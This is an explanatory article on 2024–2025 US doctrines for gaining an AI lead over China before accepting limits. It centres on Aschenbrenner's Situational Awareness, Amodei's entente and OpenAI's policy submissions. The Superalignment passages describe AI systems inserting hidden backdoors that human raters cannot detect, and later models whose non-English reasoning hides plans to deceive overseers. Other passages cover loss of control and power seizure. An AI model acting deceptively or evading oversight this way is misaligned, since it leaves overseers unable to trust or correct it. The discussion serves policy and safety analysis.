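# Entente and win-the-race doctrines in United States AI strategy, 2024–2025

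## The idea of leading first and limiting AI later

In 2024 and 2025, several American company heads, researchers, former officials and White House staff argued that the United States should secure a clear lead over China in artificial intelligence (AI) before accepting or negotiating limits on the technology. Some wanted the United States to lead alone, while others wanted it to lead a group of democracies. The position is called both "entente" and "winning the race". "Entente", a diplomatic term for a friendly understanding between states, comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. "Winning the race" comes from the title of *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump White House released in July 2025. The physicist Max Tegmark, who thinks the idea is a disaster, wrote in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that it was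 gaining ground in national security, AI safety and technology circles, where some people privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China".

Few supporters set the argument out step by step, but most of them rely on some form of these claims:

1. Advanced AI will give great, perhaps overwhelming, military and economic power to whoever has it first.
2. China is the main rival.
3. Victory for an authoritarian government would be disastrous and might be permanent.
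4. While the two sides are level, they cannot reach an agreement to hold back, or could not safely rely on one.
5. So the United States and its allies should get well ahead first, and slow down or offer terms afterwards.

Leopold Aschenbrenner comes closest to stating the whole chain. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. On 4 June 2024 he released a book-length manuscript, *Situational Awareness* (Kannegieter 2024, a sceptical review). All five claims appear in its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*.

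### The argument, step by step

How much power AI would confer depends on the kind of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which he defines again in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

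Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give its holder overwhelming power, and he supports this with a comparison to the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that rate, each calendar year brings ten or more years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's. If AI systems begin designing better AI systems (recursive self-improvement), he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough. The argument depends on this acceleration, since a two-year lead is worth only two years at the ordinary pace of military research, and he concedes that nobody knows how much friction would slow things down.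 *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, a paper from RAND, a policy research institute with close ties to the US government, rejects the picture of a sprint to a finish line. It describes a marathon in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies. If that is right, reaching AGI first matters much less.

The idea of leading first depends on China being close enough to be dangerous but far enough behind for a clear lead to be possible. In mid-2024, Aschenbrenner judged Chinese models to be, at best, as good as those of second-tier American companies. He expected that to change once the Chinese government took AGI seriously. He argued that China could outbuild the United States on the largest computing sites, because in a decade it had added roughly as much electricity-generating capacity as the United States has in total, and that it could steal the algorithms because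 American companies guarded them so badly.

Aschenbrenner worries most that an authoritarian victory would be permanent. Dictators have always faced the threat of coups and revolts, which an obedient robotic army and police would remove. Amodei calls AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate". But Beijing is not the only government that could use AI this way, and Aschenbrenner admits that anyone holding such power would find it hard not to use it. He also says he does not know what the Chinese leadership intends. The argument also depends on how likely permanent tyranny is compared with losing control of AI. A reader who thinks loss of control is more likely will care more about slowing down than about who wins.

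The argument depends most on its claim about agreement, because if the two governments could reach one, they could hold back together. Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful", reasoning from arms control. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each. Neither would have gained much from a secret crash programme, since the other could still have destroyed it. When arsenals are very small or technology is moving fast, a country that cheats can overtake all the others. If a few months' lead in AGI is decisive, an AI treaty would be unstable for the same reason.

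*The Race to AGI* (2025), by researchers at RAND, treats a similar worry as a prisoner's dilemma. Each government would most like to race while the other holds back, followed by both holding back, both racing, and, worst of all, holding back alone. Given that ranking, each side races whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Tegmark disputes the ranking. He argues that nobody knows how to control AGI and that companies will probably build it before anyone finds out, so winning would be as bad as losing. He calls this a "suicide race". If he is right, a government gains nothing by building AGI first, even if its rival is racing. Which account fits the two countries therefore depends on the technical question of whether the winner could control what it had built.

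Some cooperation may be possible short of a treaty on AGI. In another paper, which RAND summarised in its newsletter, researchers judged that at least some cooperation would probably leave both countries better placed to avoid an unwanted war, but that only deliberate diplomacy would bring it about. This is some evidence against the claim that nothing can be agreed. It does not refute Aschenbrenner's narrower point, because two governments can exchange warnings and set up hotlines without either delaying development.

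### Chips and export controls

The obvious thing to withhold from a rival in AI is compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run models. Models get predictably better as developers add compute and training tasks, a pattern known as the "scaling laws" that Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic were among the first to document. Most of that compute comes from specialised chips, which are easier to control than the other ingredients. Aschenbrenner thinks an engineer could pass on the essential recipe for a model in an hour's phone call, but chips are physical objects. Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced ones, using machines that even fewer companies can build.

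American policy began to exploit this in earnest on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department issued two rules limiting sales to China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the rules restricted advanced computing chips, items for Chinese supercomputers, and equipment for making advanced chips. Exporters needed a licence to supply any Chinese plant producing logic chips at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or below (smaller numbers mean newer technology), with similar thresholds for memory chips. The department would refuse licences for Chinese-owned plants by default. The rules also limited the help Americans could give such plants and covered some goods made abroad.

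The department gave military reasons, citing weapons of mass destruction, faster battlefield decisions and autonomous weapons systems, and also pointed to human rights abuses. It did not cite AGI. But officials also had a broader aim. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), noted that at a briefing on 13 October they described a new approach, to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. The phrase came from a speech that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had given the month before. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, observes in *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* that some allies did not think the military reasons alone justified reversing 25 years of trade policy. In its view, the larger reason was the strategic importance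 of the most capable AI models, which officials mostly did not discuss in public until 2024.

Even among supporters of chip export controls, their effectiveness is open to dispute. Aschenbrenner praised the controls but still expected China to get by with 7-nanometre chips, the generation of Nvidia's A100, at perhaps two to three times the cost for the same performance. Because chips are only part of the cost of a data centre, the total would rise by much less. Poor security at American companies could also undo the advantage the controls provide.

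### The policy in place when the doctrine spread

On 24 October 2024, the same month as Amodei's essay, President Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The White House said in a fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), that it expected advances at the frontier of AI to matter greatly for national security in the near future. The memorandum gave the government three objectives: to lead the world in developing safe and trustworthy AI, to use powerful AI for national security, and to build an international framework for governing AI. The text does not name China, but CSIS reads most of it as a plan for outcompeting China.

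To keep the lead, Biden told agencies to bring in foreign AI talent, speed up permits for data centres and power lines, and protect AI companies from espionage. He introduced limits at the same time. The AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, was to test at least two frontier models within 180 days, before their release, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The tests were voluntary for the companies. The State Department had 120 days to write a strategy for promoting international norms, including guidance on dealing with competitors.

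None of these steps depended on the lead reaching a particular size. Sullivan said trustworthy systems would let the government "move faster", because officials hesitate to adopt tools they doubt. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, argues that safety may require months of delay, which a country can accept only if it has a lead. So the memorandum reflects the doctrine's concern with staying ahead, but it is not an example of leading first and limiting later. Six weeks after it appeared, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) urged Washington to work with allies to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Zelikow and Cuéllar's co-authors included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND.

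### What the lead is for

People who agree on getting ahead in AI may want the lead for different reasons. One is to gain time for safety. Aschenbrenner wants a lead of about two years so that the leader can "cash in" part of it, for example by pausing for six months at a critical point or by moving a large share of its compute from building stronger systems to making sure it can trust them. He writes that a lead of only two months would leave no margin.

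A lead can also give a country bargaining power. This is central to Amodei's entente, in which a coalition of democracies gets ahead and then offers other states a share of the benefits if they stop competing. Aschenbrenner also wants to offer China a deal once an American victory is clear. But a country that uses part of its lead for safety has less of it left when it negotiates. A six-month pause would cut a two-year lead to eighteen months, but it would cut an eight-month lead to two, and Aschenbrenner says a country must avoid a lead that short.

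Alternatively, the lead may itself be the goal. In the epigraph to the White House's plan, President Trump calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A government with that aim has no reason to use up its lead or bargain it away. Sullivan's 2022 phrase, which called for as large a lead as possible, also sets no point at which the lead is large enough.

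### The texts and four questions about them

The main texts, in order of date, are these:

- **June 2024:** Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*.
- **July 2024:** an article in *The Washington Post* by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, on democratic and authoritarian AI.
- **October 2024:** Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*.
- **November 2024:** the annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its top recommendation, as the news site MeriTalk reported, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.
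- **July 2025:** *America's AI Action Plan*. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, describes its focus as supremacy in the race with China.
- **2026:** two later essays by Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* and *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In the second, according to Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, he asks for government power to keep dangerous models off the market.

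Four questions bring out how far they differ:

1. How large a lead does the author want, and over whom?
2. What is the lead for?
3. What restraint follows, and who accepts it?
4. What event sets the restraint off, and who judges that it has happened?

Authors tend to be vaguest about the event that would trigger the switch from leading to limiting. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal "if and when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win". He leaves open who must see this, but his reasoning requires that Beijing does, since he expects the Chinese leadership to negotiate only because it knows it has lost. AGI is also a poor marker. The commission defines it as AI at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, then adds that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a much higher bar. Two officials could apply that definition in good faith and disagree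 for years about whether AGI had arrived.

Restraint of this sort depends on a gap between the parties. Under reciprocal restraint, each side stops if the other does, and both need a way to verify that the other has stopped. A growing gap makes the first kind easier but may well make the second unworkable, because a country that is falling behind has more to lose by freezing its position. Some restraint requires neither a gap nor reciprocity. In a framework published with the 2024 memorandum, the Biden administration forbade agencies to let AI take humans out of decisions on using nuclear weapons, and it did not make the ban depend on China's conduct. Tegmark would extend that approach by having each country set binding safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as it already does for drugs and aircraft, and discuss them with other countries later.

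Aschenbrenner and Amodei both cite a nuclear precedent for leading first and limiting AI later, the American offer of peaceful atomic technology to countries that accepted limits on weapons. President Eisenhower made that offer, "Atoms for Peace", in December 1953, four years after the first Soviet bomb test. It helped to restrain countries that had no bomb. The United States agreed on reciprocal limits with the Soviet Union, its main rival, only much later, when both sides still had thousands of warheads.

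## Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness": a lead as a margin for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner graduated top of his class from Columbia University at 19. OpenAI fired him from its Superalignment team in April 2024. Lee (2024), in *Thoughts on Leopold Aschenbrenner's "situational awareness"*, recalls a report that he was fired over an alleged leak, while a course page at Aalborg University notes that he had raised security concerns. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of linked essays. He also set up an investment fund of the same name, which manages over $1.5 billion according to the Aalborg page and, as Kannegieter pointed out, bets on the essays' thesis. He therefore profits if AI advances as fast as he predicts, though the bet also suggests that he believes what he writes.

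Aschenbrenner thinks it "strikingly plausible" that AGI will arrive by 2027. He defines AGI more narrowly than usual, which AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025) sums up as AI that can do all the work of an AI researcher or engineer, without physical skills. He gets the date by extending the trend from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, when OpenAI's models went from roughly a preschooler's ability to a bright high-school student's as developers used more chips and better algorithms. He expects a second jump of about the same size by the end of 2027, from a roughly 100,000-fold gain from chips and algorithms combined. He also expects superintelligence before 2030, a trillion-dollar computing cluster that draws 100 gigawatts, and some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In *Parting Thoughts*, the last chapter, he calls this the single most likely course of the decade and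 adds that he has almost certainly got important parts of it wrong.

### From automated research to superintelligence

In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner argues that to get from AGI to superintelligence, AI only has to automate AI research, which people already do entirely on computers. It does not have to automate the whole economy first.

Aschenbrenner estimates how many automated researchers there could be by 2027, when he expects companies to own tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's A100. Each chip costs about $1 an hour to run, and at early 2024 prices a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, the fragments of words that models produce. Together the chips could therefore generate around a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, that output equals the thinking of nearly 200 million people working day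 and night. Setting aside half the chips for experiments would leave the equivalent of about 100 million researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading AI company when he wrote.

Aschenbrenner assumes that a million times more effort would make progress only ten times faster. Better algorithms had been cutting the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, so ten years of such gains in one year would multiply efficiency by about 100,000. That alone would match the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but it would start from systems as good as expert researchers.

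The tenfold figure is a judgement. The main reason to doubt it is that researchers need chips to run experiments, so a hundred million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting. Aschenbrenner answers that they would waste far less computing power by catching bugs before starting, choosing experiments better and learning more from small tests. Colleagues at AI companies told him that such care could reduce the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. He also allows that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be hard to automate, which he thinks would delay things by a couple of years. The best counterargument he has heard is from a friend, James Bradbury. If more research effort speeds up progress so much, Bradbury asks, why do tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to progress at the leading companies? Lee did not expect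 an intelligence explosion this decade, "or maybe ever". Without one, a country could fall a year behind and still catch up, as countries do with most technologies.

### Nuclear weapons and theft

Aschenbrenner thinks a country that came second could not rely on its nuclear arsenal to keep it safe. In *The Free World Must Prevail* he suggests that better sensors could find the quietest submarines, that swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. These are guesses about weapons that nobody has built. But his conclusion about decisive advantage depends on something like them being true, since a second-placed country that could still destroy American cities would not have to accept American terms. Such weapons would also make the race more dangerous, because a government that expects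 to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack while it still can. He expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous", at least at the start.

The lead could also disappear suddenly through theft. An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. The scenario that worries Aschenbrenner most is the theft of an automated researcher just as the intelligence explosion begins, which could let China start its own even if it had been far behind. In *Lock Down the Labs* he calls a healthy lead "the necessary buffer" for getting safety right, and he regards better security as the way to keep it.

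Aschenbrenner thinks the theft of algorithms is a more immediate problem than the theft of weights. He estimates that if American companies could keep their methods secret, the advantage would equal having 10 to 100 times more compute. Export controls, by comparison, might triple what Chinese companies pay for compute. In mid-2024 he predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. He cites Google DeepMind as evidence of weak defences. It is perhaps the most secure of these companies, yet it rated itself at level 0 on its own security scale. A company would need roughly level 3 to keep out North Korea and level 4 to have a chance against the most capable states.

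Aschenbrenner wants the security of a weapons programme, with data centres that have no outside connection and are guarded like military bases, and staff with security clearances who work in sealed rooms. He accepts that this would slow research, but argues that if the country lost a tenth of its speed, it would still keep nine-tenths of its progress as an advantage instead of giving all of it away. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* expects a larger slowdown, predicting that defences against a determined state would slow both safety and capabilities research "a lot". Protecting the lead would then use up part of it. Aschenbrenner warns that the situation would be worse if AGI arrived before the defences did, because the country would have to either press on, and in effect hand superintelligence to China, or wait and risk losing its lead.

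### What extra time would buy

Aschenbrenner writes that a healthy lead "will be decisive for safety" because the main method companies use to steer today's models fails once people cannot judge the models' answers. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and the company trains the model to produce more of what the raters liked. If an AI system writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has invented, a human rater cannot tell whether the code contains a hidden way in for attackers.

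An intelligence explosion would leave little time to find a replacement for supervision by human raters. In *Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner describes how developers could go in under a year from systems that raters can supervise to systems that nobody understands, while the consequences of mistakes go from embarrassing to catastrophic. The design of the systems would change too. Early ones might reason in readable English, which lets people catch a plan to deceive them, but later ones probably would not. A safety method that worked on early systems might therefore be useless within months.

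Aschenbrenner plans to make the first, slightly superhuman systems trustworthy by extending present methods, then have millions of copies work on making their successors trustworthy. At OpenAI, he helped with an early test of this idea, in which a small model supervised a larger one. The larger model made up only part of the gap between them. He considers the problem solvable but is frightened by how quickly people would have to solve it.

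Aschenbrenner wants a lead large enough to allow a temporary pause. A footnote in the security chapter of *Situational Awareness* lists uses for the pause: researchers could spend an extra six months making sure that superintelligence does not go wrong, AI systems could work on defences against newly invented weapons of mass destruction, and the people in charge would have time to think.

How much time there is depends on the rival. Suppose that the leader reaches AGI in month 0, that either country then needs 12 months to get from AGI to superintelligence, and that the leader pauses for six months on the way:

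| Lead at the start | Leader reaches superintelligence | Rival reaches superintelligence | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Month 18 | Month 14 | Rival, by 4 months |
| 12 months | Month 18 | Month 24 | Leader, by 6 months |
| 24 months | Month 18 | Month 36 | Leader, by 18 months |

A leader with a two-month lead would lose if it paused for six months, and would win only narrowly if it kept going. Aschenbrenner expects that it would keep going, racing "no holds barred" out of fear. With a two-year lead, it could pause three times and still come first. This assumes that the rival moves at the same speed and steals nothing. He doubts both, since he thinks China might take fewer precautions, and each pause gives spies six more months to copy the system.

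Aschenbrenner compares a two-year lead with a two-month lead in one chapter, and a lead of one to two years with one of one to two months in another. He does not work through the leads in between, which is awkward because he also says that a lead of "mere months" could be enough to win militarily. A country seven months ahead might therefore have enough of a lead to dominate its rival but hardly any margin for safety, and his two reasons for wanting a lead would then conflict.

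Officials would also still have to judge when to use the extra time. Aschenbrenner imagines them looking at safety tests that seem fine, apart from a few odd results that nobody can explain, while learning from intelligence reports that China has stolen the weights. A two-year lead makes it easier to stop at that point but does not make the test results any clearer.

### A government project to hold the lead

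A lead over China is also little use to an American company whose nearest American competitor is three months behind, because that competitor would overtake it during a pause. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this in *The Project*, where he writes that Western companies would have to coordinate to "spend some of our lead". He does not trust them to do so, because they have commercial incentives and he thinks none has shown that it will make large sacrifices for safety. He also thinks regulation would be too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week.

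Aschenbrenner therefore expects the government to take charge of AI development. The leading companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He says this need not mean nationalisation and could be a joint venture, with the companies working for the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He would like the Senate to confirm the senior officials so that Congress would be kept informed, as it was not during the original Manhattan Project. After the dangerous period, companies could develop civilian uses.

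Part of his reason is that he does not want private executives to hold this much power. He thinks a chief executive with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the American government. The constitution, the courts and military officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the state for more than two centuries, whereas special governance arrangements at AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". But by his own account of dictatorship, a government with an obedient robot army no longer needs officers who might refuse its orders, and that would remove this check in Washington as well as in Beijing. He says almost nobody has worked out what checks the project would need, and he does not claim to have done so.

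Aschenbrenner says he favours democracy over authoritarian control because he does not know what the right values are, and free societies can discover their mistakes and change course. This reasoning is also grounds to fear any permanent concentration of power, including an American one.

Aschenbrenner would bring foreign partners into the project. His model is the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. He would include Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their place in the chip supply chain, and other close allies for their industry.

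### Treaties and the offer to rivals

Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful", but his objection is narrower than that. He says that arms control would be "extremely unstable" in a tight race, at least in the early phase around superintelligence, and that the odds of a good enough agreement seem slim. He argues that a government will take the dangers of AI seriously only once it believes in AGI, and that by then it will also believe that falling a few months behind could be permanent. The two governments would therefore become willing to sign when each had the most to gain by cheating.

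Aschenbrenner also notes that climate treaties have done poorly, even though he thinks climate is a much easier problem. He cites research on the naval limits that followed the First World War, which he reads as showing that disarmament during fast technical change can be destabilising. He does not explain how inspectors might detect cheating. This is a gap because he expects the largest clusters to draw 100 gigawatts, and a secret programme on that scale would be hard to hide, although a smaller one that relied on stolen weights might not be.

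Aschenbrenner favours an agreement once the United States is clearly going to win. In one passage, China and other adversaries would get a promise not to interfere in their affairs and a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In another, a wider group of countries, including dictatorships, would get the benefits and a commitment that the coalition would not use superintelligence offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments about the AI systems they use, and accept restrictions on technology with military applications. He wants to make the offer before the losing side becomes desperate enough to sabotage or attack Western data centres.

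The arrangement's limits fall almost entirely on the countries that accept it. The coalition would keep its superintelligence and promise not to misuse it, and Aschenbrenner expects American power to enforce the arrangement if necessary. China would have to trust that promise from a country that, by his own account, could by then destroy China's nuclear forces.

### His answers to the four questions

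1. He wants a lead of about two years over China and other authoritarian states, and treats one year as the bottom of the acceptable range. An American-led alliance of democracies would hold it.
2. The lead is for safety, for military superiority and for bargaining. He calls the room it gives for safety perhaps the most important of these.
3. The leader would accept short delays, such as six months, or move much of its compute to safety research. Other countries would give up superintelligence altogether.
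4. Worrying evidence about the AI systems would trigger a delay, and the head of the government project would presumably decide. A clear American victory would trigger the offer. He sets no threshold for either.

Aschenbrenner has campaigned against policies such as an AI pause, and in *Parting Thoughts* he says that America cannot "simply 'pause'". He rejects a long or indefinite halt before the United States has secured its lead, but he wants a delay later, when the systems are already dangerous, that lasts only as long as the lead allows. A supporter of an early pause could fairly ask why the last few months before superintelligence are the right time to start being careful.

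### Objections to the argument

*Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024) argues that Aschenbrenner is helping to create the race he claims to describe, because officials who come to believe that a race is inevitable will fund one, and China will respond. Deogin draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who argued that governments failed to deal with the great threats of the twentieth century because they treated them as matters of national defence rather than as dangers to humanity as a whole.

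Aschenbrenner wrote that his main claim about a government project was "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that the project would happen whether or not anyone liked it. He also makes recommendations, arguing that the project should start early and that America must lead. Some evidence suggests that people acted on them. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence "hit the mainstream" with his essay, and in November 2024, less than six months later, the congressional commission proposed one. But the idea had already circulated in Silicon Valley for years, so it is hard to say how much difference his essay made.

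AGI Friday shares Tegmark's view that winning is worth little if nobody can control the result, and adds that racing makes the control problem harder to solve. It likens Aschenbrenner's plan, in which each generation of AI helps align the next, to a dangerous game of telephone. Aschenbrenner wants a large lead because he agrees that a close race is the most dangerous situation. The disagreement is mostly about whether trying for a large lead will produce one. If China speeds up in response, the United States could end up with the two-month lead he fears, and with both countries moving faster than before.

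The lead Aschenbrenner needs may also not be available. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* describes China as an "aggressive fast follower" whose companies tend to trail American ones by just months, at a fraction of the cost, and concludes that neither country is likely to gain a lasting, decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner could reply that an intelligence explosion would turn a gap of months into a huge difference in ability. That would save his claim about military power but not the safety margin, which depends on how many months the leader can lose and still be ahead.

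### How the forecasts have held up

Reviewers have generally rated Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts more favourably than his political ones. In autumn 2025, AGI Friday found that he did not look particularly wrong where he had simply extended a trend. Dubach's verdict in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, from May 2026, was more mixed. A repost of that review, *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026), lists eight technology and infrastructure predictions as confirmed, including that electric power would constrain American data centres more than chips would, and eight others as falsified. A mid-2026 scorecard, also titled *Situational Awareness* (2026), rated three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. These are individuals' gradings, and the totals depend on how each reviewer divided up the essay. Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do*, left most of the checking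 to Anthropic's Claude.

The clear miss on the scorecard, which bears directly on the lead, was Aschenbrenner's prediction about open models, whose weights anyone can download. He wrote that they would continue to play a part but would be a couple of years behind the frontier. They stayed much closer. The *Situational Awareness* scorecard treats this as a problem for his policy conclusions, because guarding weights as state secrets makes less sense when a nearly equal model is free. Security can then protect only the last few months of progress. He was right if he is read more narrowly, as saying that the very best models would stay private.

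Aschenbrenner was right that Chinese companies would become serious competitors. He expected them to do so by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms, and the evidence on theft is hard to interpret. *America's Superintelligence Project* states that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier company in the United States, which would fit his forecast of a leak by mid-2026. But he also predicted that stolen algorithms would let China match American models, and Chinese companies still trail. They may have stolen less than people suppose, or they may lack the chips to make full use of what they took. If a lack of chips is the reason, export controls have done more for the American lead than he expected, and secrecy matters less.

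The government project has yet to appear. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* described Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI leads, as a step towards it. Stargate's planned yearly investment is roughly what the Manhattan Project would cost today as a share of the economy, but the government does not command Stargate, as Aschenbrenner considers essential. In December 2026 the leading American AI companies are still separate, competing businesses. He gave the project until 2028 to appear, so he may yet be right. Until it does, no one is in a position to use the American lead for safety on everyone's behalf.

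## Altman and OpenAI: democratic AI against authoritarian AI

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued for an American lead in "Who will control the future of AI?", published in *The Washington Post* on 25 July 2024. Seven weeks earlier, Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired, had released his essays, *Situational Awareness*. Altman's article is far shorter and less alarming. He is concerned with which governments will shape the technology. He does not forecast an intelligence explosion or a military victory, and his reason for wanting a lead is not so that developers have time to slow down.

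Altman describes two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies build AI that spreads its benefits around the world. In the other, authoritarian governments or movements use AI to strengthen and extend their power. He writes that there is "no third option" and that the United States could easily lose its lead. As evidence he cites Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would rule the world, and China's stated aim of leading in AI by 2030. In a passage that OODA Loop (2024) reprinted, he predicts that if authoritarian governments took the lead, they would keep the scientific, medical and educational benefits to themselves. They would also spy on their own citizens in new ways, build better cyberweapons and make American companies hand over user data.

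Only some of these harms depend on who is ahead. A government can spy on its own citizens with AI that is a year or two behind the best, so an American lead would do little to protect them. But forcing foreign companies to hand over data takes bargaining power, which a lead might well provide. Altman also leaves out mixed outcomes, such as a world in which both sides have advanced AI and neither can dictate to the other.

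### Four steps, and a dialogue with China

The article's subtitle, *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*, states the goal. Altman proposes four steps towards it, which Fudzilla's *Democratic AI needs to be ready for Authoritarian AI* (2024) summed up as a plan to keep "the good guys" ahead:

1. **Security:** American companies, working with the government, should protect their technology well enough for the coalition to keep its lead in current and future models.
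2. **Infrastructure:** Government and industry should together build the facilities that give American companies enough computing power.
3. **Commercial diplomacy:** Washington should make clear how it will apply export controls and foreign investment rules as other countries build AI systems.
4. **International norms:** Countries should find new ways to agree on how to develop and deploy AI, with a particular focus on safety.

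Altman told Axios (2024) that he wanted a "U.S.-led global coalition" and that Washington was not yet taking the matter seriously enough. He never said how far ahead the coalition should be.

Altman's fourth step is agreeing on norms, which he writes will require the United States to engage with China and keep up a dialogue. He mentions three possible models for an international body. One is an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations. Another would link the AI safety institutes that several countries were setting up, and add an investment fund to help countries that follow democratic AI rules expand their computing capacity. The third is ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet addresses.

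These models would treat China differently. An inspection agency would be of limited use without China, whereas a fund for countries that follow democratic rules would exclude China unless its government began to follow them. Altman does not choose between the models. He commits only to talking with China, which falls well short of giving it a vote or inspecting its data centres.

### The inspection agency OpenAI proposed in 2023

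Altman had proposed something like a third option fourteen months earlier. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* (2023) reports that on 22 May 2023 he, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need an IAEA for superintelligence. The agency would oversee any project above a set level of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed their models.

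They thought tracking compute and energy use might make such inspections practical. Companies would first adopt some of the requirements voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose them before an international agency existed. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* also suggested two ways to coordinate development. Major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join, or developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grew each year.

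In 2023, OpenAI's leaders wanted AI projects inspected on the basis of their capabilities, whichever country they were in. By 2024, Altman was mainly concerned with what kind of government stood behind a project. He had not dropped the proposed inspection agency, but he now called it only one possible model. A coalition could in principle seek a lead in AI and support inspections, but seeking a lead makes inspections harder to arrange, because Beijing has less reason to admit inspectors if it thinks the countries sending them are trying to keep it behind.

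### What OpenAI asked the Trump administration for

By early 2025, the US government had made dominance in AI its official aim. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was collecting ideas for what became *America's AI Action Plan*. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, opened the company's submission of 13 March by quoting Trump's order on sustaining American "global dominance" in AI. In a summary published the same day, OpenAI (2025) also appealed to "freedom of intelligence", meaning people's freedom to use AI and benefit from it.

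In January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning models at a much lower price. OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed the American lead was narrow and shrinking. The five strategies in its submission, as listed by The American Bazaar, covered regulation, exports, copyright, infrastructure and the government's own use of AI, but did not include an international agency.

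OpenAI wanted a federal framework that would override state AI laws. Verdict reported its argument that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and give China an edge. The argument is stronger for laws on how companies train models, which mostly burden American developers, than for laws on the sale of AI products, which also bind any Chinese company that sells in the state.

AI companies train their models on huge amounts of text, much of it copyrighted, and American courts were deciding whether this counted as "fair use", which needs no permission or payment. OpenAI asked the government to protect the practice. It warned that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on anything while American ones lost fair use.

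Maginative's *OpenAI Pushes for ‘Freedom to Innovate’ in U.S. AI Action Plan* describes OpenAI's support for tighter export controls to keep advanced AI technology from China. OpenAI also wanted to promote sales to friendlier countries, which it called exporting "democratic AI". Of OpenAI's requests, these export proposals were the closest to Altman's 2024 article, since they would hold China back and enlarge the coalition.

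Fox Business reported in *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan* that OpenAI had argued China's authoritarian system made it easier for the country to expand its energy supply and gather data. In a letter to the same White House office on 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) said that keeping the lead depended on chips, data, talent and energy. It compared the 429 gigawatts of generating capacity that China added in 2024 with the 51 added in the United States, and asked Washington to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres.

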